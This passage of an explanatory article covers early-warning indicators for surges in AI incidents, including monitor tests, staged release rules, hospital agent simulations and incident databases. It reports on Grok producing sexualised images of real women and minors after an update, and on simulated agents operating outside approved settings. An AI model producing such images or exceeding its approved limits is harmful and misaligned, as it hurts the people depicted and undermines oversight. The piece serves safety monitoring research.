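| What happened to the graphs | Steps from start of change to failure | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Links rerouted through new nodes | 44 | 8.5 |
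| Links gradually disappeared | 35 | 14.5 |
| Nodes gradually disappeared | 30 | 13 |
| Nodes disappeared and unrelated links appeared | 22 | 8 |
| Both useful patterns collapsed at once | 2 | 0 |

The warning disappeared when the transition took two steps. Even in a slow transition, the model needed a second pattern to fall back on when the first one faded. In three of the gradual scenarios, the median warning came 14 to 29 steps before the failure in models with a good fallback, while in models without one the alarm typically came 3.5 steps after it.

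The real data are consistent with this. In a network of Bitcoin transactions, the shutdown of an online black market abruptly changed what illegal transactions looked like, and the monitor gave no warning in any of 15 runs. When Szandala and Raczkowski added an artificial gradual change to the same network, part of the monitor gave a median of 27 steps' warning, and it raised no false alarms in 15 runs without the change. They have not yet tested the monitor on gradual harm that arose naturally.

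Surges in AI deployment incidents often have sudden causes. TIME reports that an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December 2025 allowed users to sexualise images of real women and minors, and that by one estimate Grok was soon producing 6,700 such images per hour. If the update made this misuse possible, earlier incident counts could hardly have shown signs of declining stability.

But developers know when they will release an update, so they can compare versions directly. Suppose the old version causes 4 serious incidents per million conversations and the new one causes 16. A developer could try the new version on a million conversations first and stop the release if there are ten or more serious incidents. This rule would stop the worse version 96% of the time and one as safe as the old version less than 1% of the time. It depends on the developer detecting incidents quickly, and it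 would not catch a jailbreak that someone discovers after the full release.

### Leading indicators that change sign

Developers and companies that deploy AI agents can also track conditions that might lead to incidents. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated this for three hospital organisations that started with 4, 10 and 22 AI agents. They used two indicators, the share of agents that no longer had a responsible owner and the share operating outside their approved settings. In simulations without central oversight, they correlated each indicator with the incident rate one month later.

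| Organisation | Correlation with next month's incident rate |
|---|---|
| Small | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Large | −0.48 to −0.47 |

The same warning sign thus pointed in opposite directions. Prakash and colleagues suggest that in the large organisation the incident rate had levelled off while the indicators kept rising. The simulations covered only six months, so the correlations may mostly reflect whether the two series were rising together. Prakash and colleagues also chose the event probabilities themselves because no suitable data existed. The result is weak evidence about real hospitals, but it is a good reason to test an alarm threshold in each new deployment before using it there.

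### Tests on AI incident data

No one seems to have published a test of whether variance or AC1 changes before a surge in AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues come closest, but they looked for changes in the level of a series rather than growing fluctuations. After adjusting deepfake counts for media attention and estimated use, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Their method used data up to September 2025 to locate this change, so it did not provide an early warning.

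Their vehicle study tests the more basic question of whether a public database follows real events at all. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of these reports had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. An algorithm found five changes in level in the official series and three in the database, and only two coincided.

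The two sources cover somewhat different events, since the database also includes incidents outside California and minor collisions rarely make the news. Still, an indicator that worked perfectly on the official reports could easily fail on the database. The official series is also short, with only three 24-month windows, each of which gives AC1 a standard error of about 0.2.

New laws may produce more complete records, but probably not public ones. Mengesha and colleagues describe reporting duties in the European Union and California, and one that begins in New York in 2027, none of which requires authorities to publish the reports. Australia announced in November 2026 that a new regulator would require rapid incident reporting. Such a duty will increase the share of incidents recorded, which will raise both indicators, so analysts should treat its start date as a break in the series.

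Developers have the best data for testing whether these indicators rise before a surge. A large service could record enough flagged conversations each day to make counting noise negligible, and its developers know how many conversations took place. Analysts could choose past surges, end each data window before the surge began, and compare the indicators in those windows with the indicators in similar periods without a surge. They would also need the date of every model update and every change to the software that flags conversations, because either can change the count overnight.
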